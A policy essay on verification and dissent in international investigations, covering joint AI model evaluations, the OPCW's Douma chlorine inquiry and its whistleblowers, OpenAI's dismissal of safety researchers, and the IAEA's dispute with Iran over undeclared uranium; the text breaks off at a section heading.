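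It also advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4, and to investigate large differences. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting the set-up until the score matches the developer's loses some independence, and should also report the score from before the adjustments.

Even with perfect records, only people who have the model can repeat a test, so open weights make a disputed finding much easier to check. If CAISI reports that a Chinese open-weight model helps with hacking, Chinese government scientists can download the same file and run the same public benchmark. If they announce a different result, possibly by choosing settings that produce it, a university in Brazil or India can run both versions and see which result is better supported. Private benchmarks make this harder because the accused state has the model but not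 the questions.

The developer of a closed model controls who can replicate tests on it. In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with system-level safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities, but customers get versions with the safeguards on. Anyone with the hardware can now check Kimi K3's score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, but hardly anyone can check the American scores that the institutes compared it with. The finding that Kimi K3 lags well behind the best American models depends on both sets of scores.

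American developers could make the comparison repeatable without releasing their weights. They could keep the exact version that the institutes tested, with safeguards off, and let an evaluator that both governments accept rerun the tasks under supervision. Singapore's institute, which has helped lead all three of the network's exercises, would be a reasonable candidate. Beijing could add its own tasks, and the evaluator would publish those results with the rest.

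## Dissent within the investigating team

An outside laboratory can repeat a test, but only the original investigators know which doubts arose and how they were handled. Investigators often disagree about evidence. If the published report omits a disagreement, a government that wants to discredit the finding can present the omission as a cover-up. Russia did this with the OPCW's investigation of the 2018 attack at Douma, and some of the OPCW's decisions made it easier.

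### The attack and the early drafts

On the evening of 7 April 2018, reports spread of a chemical attack on Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. Videos showed bodies in an apartment building and two yellow industrial gas cylinders. One cylinder lay on the building's roof terrace over a hole in the concrete, and the other lay on a bed in a different building under a hole in the roof. Witnesses told inspectors that 43 people had died. Syria accused a rebel group of faking the scene. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites in response, so three powerful OPCW members had committed themselves to blaming Syria before any inspector reached the town.

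The FFM team entered Douma on 21 April. Three days earlier, attackers had fired on security officers scouting the sites, and two people reportedly died, according to OPCW's *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), a June draft that later leaked. The victims of the alleged chemical attack had been buried before the inspectors arrived, and the team never examined a body. Syrian officials also kept the team out of some apartments in the building with the terrace. But the inspectors took their own samples in the town while Syrian officials watched, so the chain of custody was much stronger than at Khan Shaykhun.

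Brendan Whelan, a chemist with more than 16 years at the OPCW, wrote most of the first draft, which ran to over 100 pages. He had stayed at the command post in Damascus because he had not completed the training for field work. According to Al-Bab, a website that firmly defends the OPCW's findings on Syria, he left several questions open and listed "a non chemical-related incident" as one possible explanation of the deaths.

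Senior officials then had the draft shortened, and its wording became firmer. According to the June version, the team had "sufficient evidence at this time" to determine that chlorine, or a similar chemical, had probably come from the cylinders. Whelan protested by email on 22 June, arguing that nobody had established where the gas came from and that "high levels" was the wrong description for compounds the laboratories had mostly measured in parts per billion.

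The interim report of 6 July, which the United Nations (2018) later circulated to the Security Council, no longer contained the claim. The OPCW wrote only that laboratories had found chlorinated compounds but no nerve agents, and that the team was still working to establish their significance. It later stated that Whelan had agreed to this text in writing. So far, dissent had worked as it should, because an objection from inside the team had stopped an overstatement before publication.

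The final report followed on 1 March 2019, six months after Whelan's contract had ended. The team found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and thought the chemical was probably chlorine gas. They based this on witnesses, samples, digital material and advice from outside experts in toxicology and ballistics, according to Bellingcat's *The OPCW FFM's Report on the April 7th 2018 Douma Chemical Attack* (2019).

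### The leaks

Around 13 May 2019, the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of British academics who doubted the official account of several attacks, published a 15-page engineering assessment by Ian Henderson. Henderson, who had helped measure and process the cylinders, concluded that both had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. *New leaks shatter OPCW's attacks on Douma whistleblowers* describes him as a South African engineer with extensive military experience. The Ron Paul Institute reprinted that article from The Grayzone, an American website that champions both dissenters.

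In October 2019 Whelan, using the name "Alex", presented documents to a sympathetic panel in Brussels. WikiLeaks began publishing his email and other papers in November. The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, defended the final report, while Russia and its allies seized on the email and Henderson's assessment, according to Arab News. In January 2020 Henderson spoke by video to a meeting Russia organised for Security Council members.

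Russia may have seen Henderson's work before the public did. On 26 April 2019, 17 days before the leak, it sent the OPCW a critique of the final report, arguing that the cylinders had probably been placed "manually rather than dropped from an aircraft". Al-Bab treats the critique's resemblance to Henderson's work as a sign that Russia already had his document. This is plausible but unproven, because engineers studying the same photographs could have reached the same view independently.

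### How the cylinders arrived

Late in 2018 the FFM commissioned separate studies from three outside experts in different countries. OPCW (2019), a set of written replies to Syria and Russia, says that the experts received all the photographs, videos and measurements, and used different methods, including computer simulations of a steel cylinder hitting reinforced concrete. All three found that the cylinders could have made the holes. In their simulations of the bedroom, the cylinder went through the roof, hit the floor at a lower speed and carried on to the bed.

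Russia's most detailed objection concerned the height of the drop. The FFM's charts covered impact speeds of 30 to 60 metres per second, which correspond to falls of roughly 45 to 180 metres. Russia argued that Syrian helicopters did not fly below 2,000 metres over towns, and that a cylinder dropped from there would land at about 200 metres per second and do far more damage. The OPCW replied that it had made no assumptions about height.

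It could have given a better answer. Russia's figure is the speed of an object that falls 2,000 metres through a vacuum. In air, an object stops accelerating once drag balances its weight, at a speed of

√(2mg / ρCA),

where m is its mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, ρ the density of air, A the area facing the airflow and C a drag coefficient, which is about 1 for a cylinder falling on its side. The cylinders measured about 140 by 35 centimetres, so A is 0.49 square metres. If one weighed 130 kilograms when full, which is an assumption, it would reach only about 66 metres per second on its side, however high the helicopter flew.

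That is just above the range the FFM used, and the OPCW believed the bedroom cylinder had landed flat, so Russia's objection largely fails for that cylinder. The objection is stronger for the terrace cylinder, because a cylinder falling nose first from 2,000 metres could have reached roughly 145 metres per second. However, the FFM's experts thought this one had first struck the roof above the terrace and slowed down.

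Some of the OPCW's other answers were better than this one, and some were worse:

| Objection from Syria or Russia | The OPCW's answer | How well it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of TNT show that an explosion made the bedroom hole | After weeks of fighting, TNT turned up in 20 of the 33 environmental samples | Well: the traces no longer point to a blast at that spot |
| A shell made the terrace hole and left soot and fragment marks | The damage lacked a shell's fragment pattern, and a witness said someone had lit a fire there later | Reasonably, but detailed photographs would help outsiders to judge |
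| The bedroom hole is more than twice as wide as the cylinder | The cylinder landed flat with a metal frame attached | Plausibly |
| Two laboratories reported the same chlorinated compound in only one sample | Each laboratory's findings are "considered factual" | Badly: it doesn't explain why they differed |
| Syria received its share of the samples about six months late | The agreed rules set no deadline | Correct, but the delay made the share less useful as a check |

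The critics were also sometimes careless. *Briefing note on the Final Report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* claims that the FFM considered no competing explanation, but the team had considered and rejected an explosion as the cause of the terrace hole.

On balance, the FFM's account of the cylinders is more convincing than Henderson's. Three experts who had the full data and used different methods agreed with one another, whereas he relied on university professors who had studied only one of the two cylinders. But Henderson's assessment is public, and the OPCW published neither the three experts' studies nor their names, so a reader who distrusts the OPCW cannot check their work.

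The OPCW's reason for leaving out Henderson's assessment was also weak. According to Al-Bab's *Whistleblower versus watchdog* (2019), the organisation explained that the assessment pointed towards who was to blame, which was outside the FFM's mandate, and that it had passed the document to the new attribution team. Saying that the cylinders were dropped from an aircraft does come close to naming a culprit, because only the government side had helicopters. But the FFM's job was to establish whether there had been a chemical attack, and the case for one would have been much weaker if someone had carried the cylinders into position.

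### Chlorine in the wood

Chlorine gas disperses quickly, so the inspectors had to look for its traces. All the wood samples from the two sites contained bornyl chloride, which can form when a reactive chemical containing chlorine reacts with a compound in pine resin. The laboratories also found chlorinated phenols. In the June draft, the team inferred that the wood had come into contact with chlorine gas or another reactive chemical containing chlorine, a description that would also fit household bleach.

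In his account of the dispute for The Grayzone, Whelan argues that the final report should have disclosed that trichlorophenol levels were no different from those in the natural environment. In the June draft, officials had called the levels of chlorinated compounds "high" and said the compounds were not naturally present. These statements are hard to reconcile, and readers need the concentrations at both sites and in similar buildings with no reported exposure to judge between them. Such comparisons are more important because some industries have used trichlorophenol to preserve wood.

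A later laboratory study may help. Hamzah (2023) exposed concrete of different ages to chlorine gas and to bleach, and found that the two left distinct patterns of compounds. The oldest concrete produced the most compounds, so an investigator would need to know a building's age. The study did not use samples from Douma, but the OPCW or Syria could apply its method to the portions of the Douma samples they kept, if those have not degraded.

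By April 2019 Russia did not dispute that there may have been chlorine on the cylinders. It disputed how the cylinders got there, so the chlorinated traces matter less to the diplomatic dispute than to Whelan's complaint about scientific standards.

### How the victims died

The hardest omission to defend concerns toxicology. In June 2018 Whelan and colleagues from the OPCW visited military toxicologists in Germany. TRANSCEND Media Service's *'Highly Protected'* (2026), a reprint of an article by The Grayzone's Aaron Maté, reports from leaked documents that the Germans thought the deaths did not fit chlorine. The victims seemed to have collapsed almost at once, in piles in the middle of rooms, and to have foamed heavily at the mouth. Chlorine irritates the eyes and throat immediately, so people usually try to escape, and the fluid it causes in the lungs often takes hours to build up. The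 head of the OPCW's laboratory at the time noted that the experts had even raised the possibility that the attack was staged.

The final report mentions neither this opinion nor the visit. During Whelan's later legal case, the OPCW complained that his letters to Arias contained detailed information from toxicology experts that "was not included in the Final Report". Maté calls this an admission of censorship. The OPCW confirmed the omission, but it did not explain it or concede that the Germans were right.

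The Germans' opinion was not decisive either, because nobody had examined the bodies and they had to judge from images and other people's accounts. The FFM concluded that someone had used a chemical as a weapon, which does not require that chlorine killed all 43 people. The team admitted in the final report that, without autopsies, it could not link the symptoms to a specific chemical. Maté therefore overstates the conflict when he writes that the German view would have "explicitly contradicted" the conclusion. In 2023, the IIT found reasonable grounds to hold the Syrian government responsible, according to UN News' *'Reasonable grounds' to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*.

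Still, the bodies were the main reason to suspect a lethal attack, and the FFM listed expert toxicology among the grounds for its conclusion. A reader would assume that all the toxicologists it consulted supported that conclusion, or at least did not object.

Russia also asked how 60 to 70 kilograms of chlorine, leaking through a three-centimetre opening into a well-ventilated room on the fourth floor, could have killed people mainly on the first and second floors. The OPCW answered that it had not tried to relate the deaths to the amount of chlorine because it did not know enough about the building and its air flow.

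A rough estimate suggests there was enough chlorine to kill. If it all evaporated, 65 kilograms would make about 22 cubic metres of gas, which would sink because chlorine is about two and a half times as dense as air. If only a twentieth of that gas mixed into 1,000 cubic metres of rooms and stairwell, the concentration would average about 1,100 parts per million, and 1,000 can kill within minutes. This answers Russia's objection, but it doesn't explain the toxicologists' point that so few of the victims seem to have fled.

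### How the OPCW treated the dissenters

Whelan wrote to Arias in March and April 2019 and asked for a meeting. He stressed that he was questioning what the report had left out, not whether an attack had happened. On 21 May the OPCW published 19 pages of replies to two hostile governments, Syria and Russia, many of them point by point. Whelan, the chemist who had drafted the original report, received a less detailed reply on 7 June. By his account, it addressed none of his concerns and reminded him of his secrecy agreement. When he tried again in August through two former colleagues, Arias's chief of cabinet told them that the Director-General's instructions were to "not engage with this person".

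In February 2020, the OPCW published the results of the inquiry into the leaks in its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020). Outside investigators had interviewed 29 people, though Henderson ("Inspector A") and Whelan ("Inspector B") refused to cooperate. The investigators found too little evidence to say that either man had leaked the assessment to the website, but they concluded that both had shared confidential information with people who had no need to know it.

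The case against Henderson was more serious. According to the inquiry, he supported the FFM but was never a member. The team leader told him not to contact outsiders, but he engaged the professors anyway and gave them a USB drive with material in the OPCW's most secret category. He later obtained written permission to work with a university, but the investigators concluded that he had misled the official who gave it. The Grayzone disputes this account, citing Henderson's written testimony to the UN. If the inquiry is right about the USB drive, the OPCW had good reason to discipline him, whatever the merits of his engineering.

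The OPCW also argued that both men had stopped work before most of the analysis took place. This is fair for the cylinders, since the three outside studies came later. It is weaker for the chemistry, because by 22 May 2018, three months before Whelan left, laboratories had reported on 31 of the 44 FFM samples that were eventually analysed.

Arias had a conflict of interest. Whelan had complained about a report issued under Arias's authority. Arias then ordered the inquiry, appointed the investigators and decided on the penalty, which for Whelan was a censure and a lifetime ban from working for the OPCW. Arias told member states that the two were "not whistleblowers" and that their conclusions were "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong".

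International organisations are generally immune from national courts, so Whelan took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for the OPCW and other bodies. The tribunal ruled in his favour in Judgment 5122, around November 2025, but the ruling received little attention until The Grayzone published his account on 30 April 2026. The tribunal set aside the OPCW's disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022 because the organisation had not properly told him the charges and had denied him due process. It awarded him 20,000 euros in moral damages, though he had sought 350,000, and 2,000 euros in costs.

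The judges did not decide what happened in Douma, as both sides acknowledge. Al-Bab points this out to Whelan's supporters, and Almassian concedes it in *Whistleblower Vindicated* while celebrating the ruling. Whelan nevertheless writes that the case confirmed the inspectors' core allegations. Documents from the case support two of these, on the omitted toxicology and the refusal to engage with him, but the court did not find that managers had rigged the investigation.

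Tribunals often decide such cases on narrow grounds. In February 2025 the same tribunal rejected a retaliation claim by Francesco Zambon, a former World Health Organization official, but awarded him 15,000 Swiss francs because the WHO had not publicly distanced itself from a colleague's remarks about him, according to Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon*. Winning or losing such a case therefore gives little indication of whether a dissenter was right about the underlying science.

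### What the omissions cost

Whelan was right that the June 2018 wording overstated the evidence and that the OPCW should have told readers about the toxicologists. Henderson was probably wrong about the cylinders. Neither man showed that the final conclusion was false, and a chlorine attack remains the better explanation. The OPCW still damaged its credibility by leaving out evidence that a neutral expert would have wanted to weigh.

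The leaks persuaded few governments. Al-Bab's *Denying the obvious* records that when Syria proposed an open debate on Douma among the member states, only Russia, China, Iran, Venezuela, Belarus and Nicaragua supported it. But the leaks led some readers to stop giving the OPCW the benefit of the doubt. *The evidence we were never meant to see about the Douma 'gas' attack*, a 2019 column in the Independent, explains that its writer had trusted the OPCW to tell the whole truth until he learned that it had concealed Henderson's dissent.

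A few paragraphs in the final report could have prevented much of this. The FFM could have written that one group of toxicologists considered the deaths inconsistent with chlorine and that an engineer had reached a different conclusion about the cylinders, and then explained why the team disagreed with them. Russia would certainly have quoted those paragraphs, but it could not have presented the dissent as a secret, and it would have had to answer the team's reasons.

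### Ways to record a disagreement

US intelligence agencies print dissents in the same document as the majority's judgement. In a secret joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes issued in October 2002, most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote in the estimate, under its own name, that the evidence did not "add up to a compelling case". It also doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for enriching uranium. The Energy Department, whose laboratories employed the government's leading centrifuge specialists, shared that doubt.

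The dissenters were right, and they included the people who understood centrifuges best, but the public could not tell this from the unclassified version. In that version, released days before Congress voted to authorise the war, the agencies wrote that "most" specialists thought the tubes were for enrichment and "some" did not. The government released the bureau's dissent only in July 2003, after the invasion. The bureau had wrongly agreed with the majority that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so the right to dissent does not guarantee that anyone will notice a mistake.

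The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, requires its authors to answer in writing every comment that experts and governments make on successive drafts. It publishes the comments and answers after the report. Its 2021 report on the physical science received 78,007 comments. Many answers are only a few words long, but an outsider can look up whether anyone raised a particular objection and how the authors dealt with it.

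This record is valuable partly because it can embarrass the IPCC. In its 2007 assessment, the panel wrongly wrote that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. When the mistake became public, the published comments showed that the Japanese government had asked how certain the claim was and that the authors had let it stand. In 2010, a review by the world's science academies criticised how such comments were handled and recommended a stronger role for the editors who check the authors' answers. Without the record, the reviewers would have found it much harder to identify which step had failed.

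A member of an investigation can also publish a separate opinion. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman agreed with the presidential commission about the cause, but wrote an appendix on how NASA estimated risk. He reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights. The appendix did not weaken the commission's finding about the cause, and many people now remember it better than the main report.

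Feynman was famous and did not depend on NASA for his living. Most inspectors are in a weaker position, a problem courts have also faced. Judges at the European Court of Human Rights serve a single nine-year term and may publish dissents under their own names. Judges at the European Union's Court of Justice serve renewable six-year terms, and the court publishes no dissents, which makes it harder for a government to punish a judge by refusing to reappoint them. An inspector on a short contract is more like an EU judge, so a report could describe the dissenter's expertise and reasons without naming them, provided the organisation keeps the signed original.

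Of these methods, written replies probably suit technical findings best, because they require the majority to explain its reasoning. The team can settle most objections this way and print only the few that remain, as the American agencies do. The dissent must also appear in every version of the report, including the summary that politicians and journalists will read.

### Whether a published dissent helps the opponent

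If a team publishes a minority view, a hostile government will quote it and ignore the reply. The government might also press one of its own nationals on an international team to write a dissent, or a manager might weaken a sound conclusion to make a report unanimous. These are real drawbacks, but hiding dissent also does harm, even if the dissent never leaks.

Suppose that a neutral reader is 80% confident in a team's findings before she knows whether anyone dissented. Suppose also that somebody on the team objects to 30% of sound findings and 80% of wrong ones. If the organisation always publishes dissent, she can learn something from every report:

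| What she reads | Share of reports | Her confidence in the finding |
|---|---|---|
| No dissent, from an organisation that always publishes it | 60% | 93% |
| A dissent | 40% | 60% |
| No dissent, from an organisation that never publishes it | 100% | 80% |

A published dissent rightly lowers her confidence, because objections are more common when the finding is wrong. But when an organisation publishes its dissents, she has more reason to believe its unanimous reports. An organisation that hides disagreements loses this benefit, because she cannot tell whether a report without a dissent was unanimous. If a hidden dissent then leaks, her confidence will probably fall below 60%, because she will also wonder what else the organisation has left out.

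The figures are invented. The advantage disappears if dissent is equally common for sound and wrong findings, which a government could arrange by having someone object to every finding. The best defence is to require dissenters to identify the evidence they dispute and explain how it would change the conclusion. The team can answer such a specific objection in a paragraph, and neutral experts will soon recognise a dissenter who never makes one.

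Some details, such as a witness's identity, must stay confidential, but this rarely justifies hiding the disagreement. The OPCW could have reported that toxicologists disagreed without identifying them or the people they had seen in the videos.

### OpenAI's dismissals

AI evaluators now face similar disputes. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

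The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

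The two accounts may be partly compatible, because a researcher can break a rule about confidential material while doing work the company assigned. Outsiders can't tell whether they are without seeing the messages and the policies. Henderson's dealings with his professors raised the same difficulty. He received an instruction not to contact outsiders and, later, written permission to work with a university, so each side could cite a document in its favour.

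A company or institute can prevent much of this by agreeing on a clear rule for outside contact before the work starts. The rule should name the outside evaluators, list what staff may share with them and on which systems, and identify one person who can approve exceptions in writing. Staff should copy their messages to a log that neither they nor their manager can edit, so that an independent reviewer can compare the log with the rule if a dispute arises. OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators, which makes this more urgent because their staff will be talking to the evaluators every day.

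Evaluators also need a protected channel that bypasses the managers responsible for the finding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to let certain safety staff report anonymously inside the company and to update them on their reports. It also protects them if they go to the state attorney general or federal authorities. But it mainly covers catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law, so an evaluator who thinks a report overstates or understates a hacking score might not qualify. Nor does the law protect disclosures to METR. Companies would have to cover these cases in their own rules.

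Whoever receives an objection should answer it in writing by a fixed date, before publication if possible, and explain what evidence would change the answer. Someone else, with no responsibility for the disputed report, should decide on any discipline. The tribunal's ruling for Whelan suggests that, at a minimum, staff accused of a breach must also know the charges and be able to respond before anyone imposes a penalty.

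Hashes can settle later arguments about who objected to what, and when. An evaluator can deposit the hash of her dissent with a neutral body on the day she submits it, and the organisation can do the same with its reply. Institutes that test models jointly could exchange hashes before agreeing on a common text, so that each could later show whether its staff had raised objections that the joint report left out.

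## Open methods and confidential evidence

A hash can prove that an inspector recorded an objection on a certain day, but readers need to see some of the evidence to judge the finding itself. An accused government will exploit whatever investigators withhold, as Russia did over Douma. Yet publishing everything may get a witness killed or show readers how to build a weapon. Organisations can partly avoid this choice by publishing some parts of a finding and keeping the rest confidential.

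### What outsiders can check

| What investigators disclose | What an outsider can then check | Usual reason for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Method: how they sampled, tested and scored | Whether the test could detect the thing, and how often it gives false alarms | A cheat could prepare for the test |
| Data: measurements, logs, images | Whether the reported result is right | State or company secrets, dangerous detail |
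| Sources: who supplied information | Whether the source knew the facts or had a motive to lie | Someone could be hurt, or the source could dry up |
| Reasoning: the steps from evidence to conclusion | Whether the conclusion follows, and whether another fits as well | Seldom a good one |

Most good reasons for secrecy concern data and sources. A Syrian who handed over a soil sample may have had relatives in territory that the accused government controlled. The design of an enrichment plant is a state secret, and it would help other countries build one. The angle of a photograph can reveal who took it. In AI, publishing a list of questions about pathogens with a model's correct answers would give readers part of a recipe for making one.

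Investigators can nearly always publish their reasoning if they replace the sensitive details with general descriptions. For example, they can write that two people who did not know each other described the same equipment, without identifying the people or the equipment. Readers should be more suspicious of an organisation that won't even do this.

The accused state needs more detail than the public does, because it can't rebut a charge it hasn't seen, but it is also best placed to punish a source or remove evidence from a site. British courts have faced a similar problem in some deportation cases since the late 1990s. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, reads the secret evidence and challenges it on behalf of the person facing deportation, but generally can't discuss it with that person after reading it. The IAEA has no equivalent, and its long dispute with Iran suggests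 that it would benefit from one.

### Uranium where Iran had declared none

Iran's safeguards agreement requires the country to declare all its nuclear material. In early 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of documents about Iran's past nuclear weapons work from a building in Tehran. That September Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran had also kept nuclear equipment and material in a warehouse in the city's Turquzabad district.

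Inspectors took samples at Turquzabad in 2019 and at two other undeclared sites, Varamin and Marivan, in 2020. At all three they found uranium particles "of anthropogenic origin" (IAEA, 2025), meaning that people had processed the uranium. Inspectors typically collect such samples by wiping dust from surfaces with cotton cloth. Laboratories then pick out specks a few thousandths of a millimetre across and measure the isotopes in each one. About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a higher share shows that someone has enriched the uranium. At a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, Iran had cleared the ground so thoroughly by 2004 that inspectors had nothing to sample.

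Some of the particles contained enriched uranium. Iran International puts the maximum enrichment at 19%, and Iran's government puts it at 18%. The IAEA had "no assessment regarding the source". The particles therefore show that processed uranium had reached these places, but not who brought it or when.

Iran at first played down the result. Behrouz Kamalvandi, spokesman for its atomic energy organisation, said that "particles can fly anywhere" and that the warehouse belonged to a private company where anything could have happened (Institute for Science and International Security, 2019).

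### Intelligence from other governments

The IAEA has no spies, so it often learns of hidden sites from governments' intelligence agencies. These governments usually want a particular result, so they may pass on only the documents that suit them, and sometimes the documents are fake. In February 2003 the United States gave the IAEA papers that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Inspectors soon worked out that they were forgeries, partly through ordinary internet searches. One letter carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years before its date. The IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council on 7 March that the papers were not authentic, but the United States still invaded Iraq less than two weeks later.

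Intelligence is safest to use as a lead that inspectors can test for themselves. Netanyahu's claim about Turquzabad implied that one particular warehouse should contain nuclear traces, and inspectors found them. If Israel had invented the story, finding processed uranium there would have been an extraordinary coincidence, unless someone had planted it. The samples gave the IAEA evidence that didn't depend on trusting Netanyahu. But they didn't authenticate every page of the archive, because a forger could easily mix genuine addresses with false documents.

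The accused state often can't examine such documents. In 2008 and 2009, during an earlier investigation, the IAEA complained that governments would not let it give Iran copies of papers it wanted Iran to explain. In the current investigation, the agency writes that it gave Iran the "detailed information" behind its 2019 questions. But Iran says it first read some of the allegations in the IAEA's May 2025 report.

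### The May 2025 report

In November 2024 the IAEA Board asked the Director General, Rafael Grossi, for a full assessment "based on all information available" (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). His staff delivered the 22-page assessment on 31 May 2025. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), who wanted the Board to send the case to the Security Council, summarise it site by site in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*.

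The IAEA concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme. It assessed that Varamin was a pilot plant for converting uranium into other chemical forms. Iran emptied the plant in about 2004, sorted the equipment into 13 containers, and later stored some of it at Turquzabad until 2018. The agency also assessed that Iran carried out four explosive tests at Marivan in 2003, using full-scale versions of the system that compresses a bomb's core. Iran also planned to test a complete device with ordinary uranium in place of bomb material, but the IAEA had no information about whether that test took place.

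According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the IAEA concluded that Iran had run this programme until the early 2000s, but found "no credible indications" of a similar one still running. Each side in the dispute tends to quote only one of these findings.

In its account of Grossi's speech to the Board on 9 June, UN News' *Lack of cooperation from Iran hampers nuclear checks, says atomic energy watchdog* lists Turquzabad instead of Lavisan-Shian among the three sites of the old programme. Iran used the Turquzabad warehouse from 2009 to 2018, so it can hardly have been part of a programme that ended years earlier. The error may be in the speech or in the summary, and it doesn't affect the finding, but an agency facing hostile readers should make sure its speeches match its reports.

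On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3 (Russia, China and Burkina Faso), with 11 abstentions. According to the draft quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA’s Board of Governors Finds Iran Isn’t Complying with Nuclear Obligations*, the case raised questions "within the competence of the United Nations Security Council". But the Board did not report Iran to the Council until September 2026. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) explains that the Board had put off this step at five meetings to give Iran more time. The staff's evidence about the old sites hardly changed in those 15 months, so the timing was plainly a political choice.

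Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the vote, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Iran's leaders said that the IAEA's report had given the attackers a pretext. Alvira mentions reports that Israel timed its strikes to follow the resolution and used it to justify war. Darya Dolzikova, a researcher at the British defence think tank RUSI, points out in *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* that Israel cited its own intelligence. The IAEA could not have prevented others from misusing its report, and its statement that it saw no sign of a current programme was, if anything, an argument against bombing. Still, any state considering opening its plants to inspectors will remember that the bombing came soon after the report and the vote.

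### Iran's objections

Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA (2025) replied to the May report within three days, in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran*. The IAEA circulated the note to every member state, as it does when a government asks, so outsiders can compare the objections with the report paragraph by paragraph.

Iran mainly complained that the assessments of the four sites were "entirely derived from the unsubstantiated documents and baseless claims" of Israel, which it said included forged papers, dubious photographs of neutron detectors and one poor satellite image. This is wrong about the particles, because the inspectors collected them themselves. Iran in effect concedes this by writing that it has tried everything to find out where they came from. The complaint is fairer about the explosive tests at Marivan, since outsiders can't examine the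 documents behind that conclusion. The IAEA answers that it uses all relevant information, as the Board asked. Iran replied that "all information available" can't include material from a hostile intelligence service. That rule would protect any state whose secrets only its enemies could uncover. It would be more reasonable to demand that the IAEA say which conclusions would hold without the Israeli material.

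Iran also claimed that saboteurs had contaminated Varamin and Turquzabad, and that its security services had recently found further clues. Sabotage is conceivable, since Israel had assassinated Iranian scientists, and agents who could steal an archive could presumably contaminate a warehouse. But the IAEA found particles with the same signature at Turquzabad and at a declared laboratory in Tehran, so a saboteur would probably have needed uranium with a matching history. Sabotage also doesn't explain why the containers left Turquzabad. Iran says that workers dismantled them on site and that scrap moves through the area all the time. Grossi told the Board that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for the particles. Iran promised to supply supporting documents "in due course", but by June 2026 it had stopped discussing the old sites with the IAEA.

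Iran also objected that the Board had closed the file on its past work in December 2015. That objection fails for the particles, because inspectors did not collect them until 2019 and 2020. The Arms Control Association adds that the IAEA was trying to account for missing material, whatever its past purpose, and that Iran could have helped without confessing to a weapons programme. Iran has a better case on Lavisan-Shian and Marivan. The IAEA classed the questions there as "no longer outstanding", then explained that this did not mean "resolved", a distinction few outsiders would guess.

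Iran called the whole exercise political. Dolzikova finds this unconvincing as a criticism of the technical work, because the concerns have persisted under several Directors General. Iran also defended its record of cooperation in a note, which the IAEA also issued in French as *Communication de la mission permanente de la République islamique d’Iran* (2025). Citing the IAEA's own reporting, it said it had received 493 of the 682 inspections in its group of 32 states in 2024. But the dispute is about undeclared sites, and inspectors spent that effort mainly on sites Iran had declared.

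Iran's objection about procedure deserves the most attention. Iran wrote that the IAEA had never raised the uranium cylinders at Varamin with it or shown it the data behind the matching signatures, although a footnote in the report implied otherwise. Outsiders can't tell who is right because the letters are confidential. The IAEA could settle much of this by publishing an index of what it had sent to Iran, giving the date and subject of each item but not its contents.

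The IAEA had a reason to be guarded. According to Albright and colleagues, it reported conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask. A state that knows the questions in advance can prepare the site before inspectors arrive. But the IAEA did not explain how Iran obtained the documents, so readers have to take this accusation on trust as well.

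### Measurements and inferences

The conclusions in the dispute rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Statement | Status | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Processed uranium was present at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan | Measured | The inspectors' own samples |
| Containers moved to and from Turquzabad between 2010 and 2018 | Observed | Satellite images |
| Those containers held equipment from Varamin | Inferred | Images, particles and, probably, supplied documents |
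| Iran ran four full-scale explosive tests at Marivan in 2003 | Inferred | Probably supplied documents |
| Iran had 432.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% in June 2025 | Measured | Inspectors' checks |
| It had a further 8 kg | Estimated | Past operating records of the plants |
| Iran has no comparable programme now | Not established | Inspectors saw no credible sign of one, but had limited access |

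If the IAEA printed a table like this in its own reports, a reader who distrusted Israel could discount two rows and keep the rest. Iran would also find it harder to dismiss the samples by attacking the documents.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sometimes carefully separates what it observes from what it concludes. In early 2026, it reported that satellite images showed vehicles regularly visiting the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. It also saw activity at the enrichment sites of Natanz and Fordow, but wrote that without access it could not "confirm the nature and the purpose of the activities", according to Newsday. A government that wanted another war could have claimed that the vehicle visits showed much more.

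### The missing uranium

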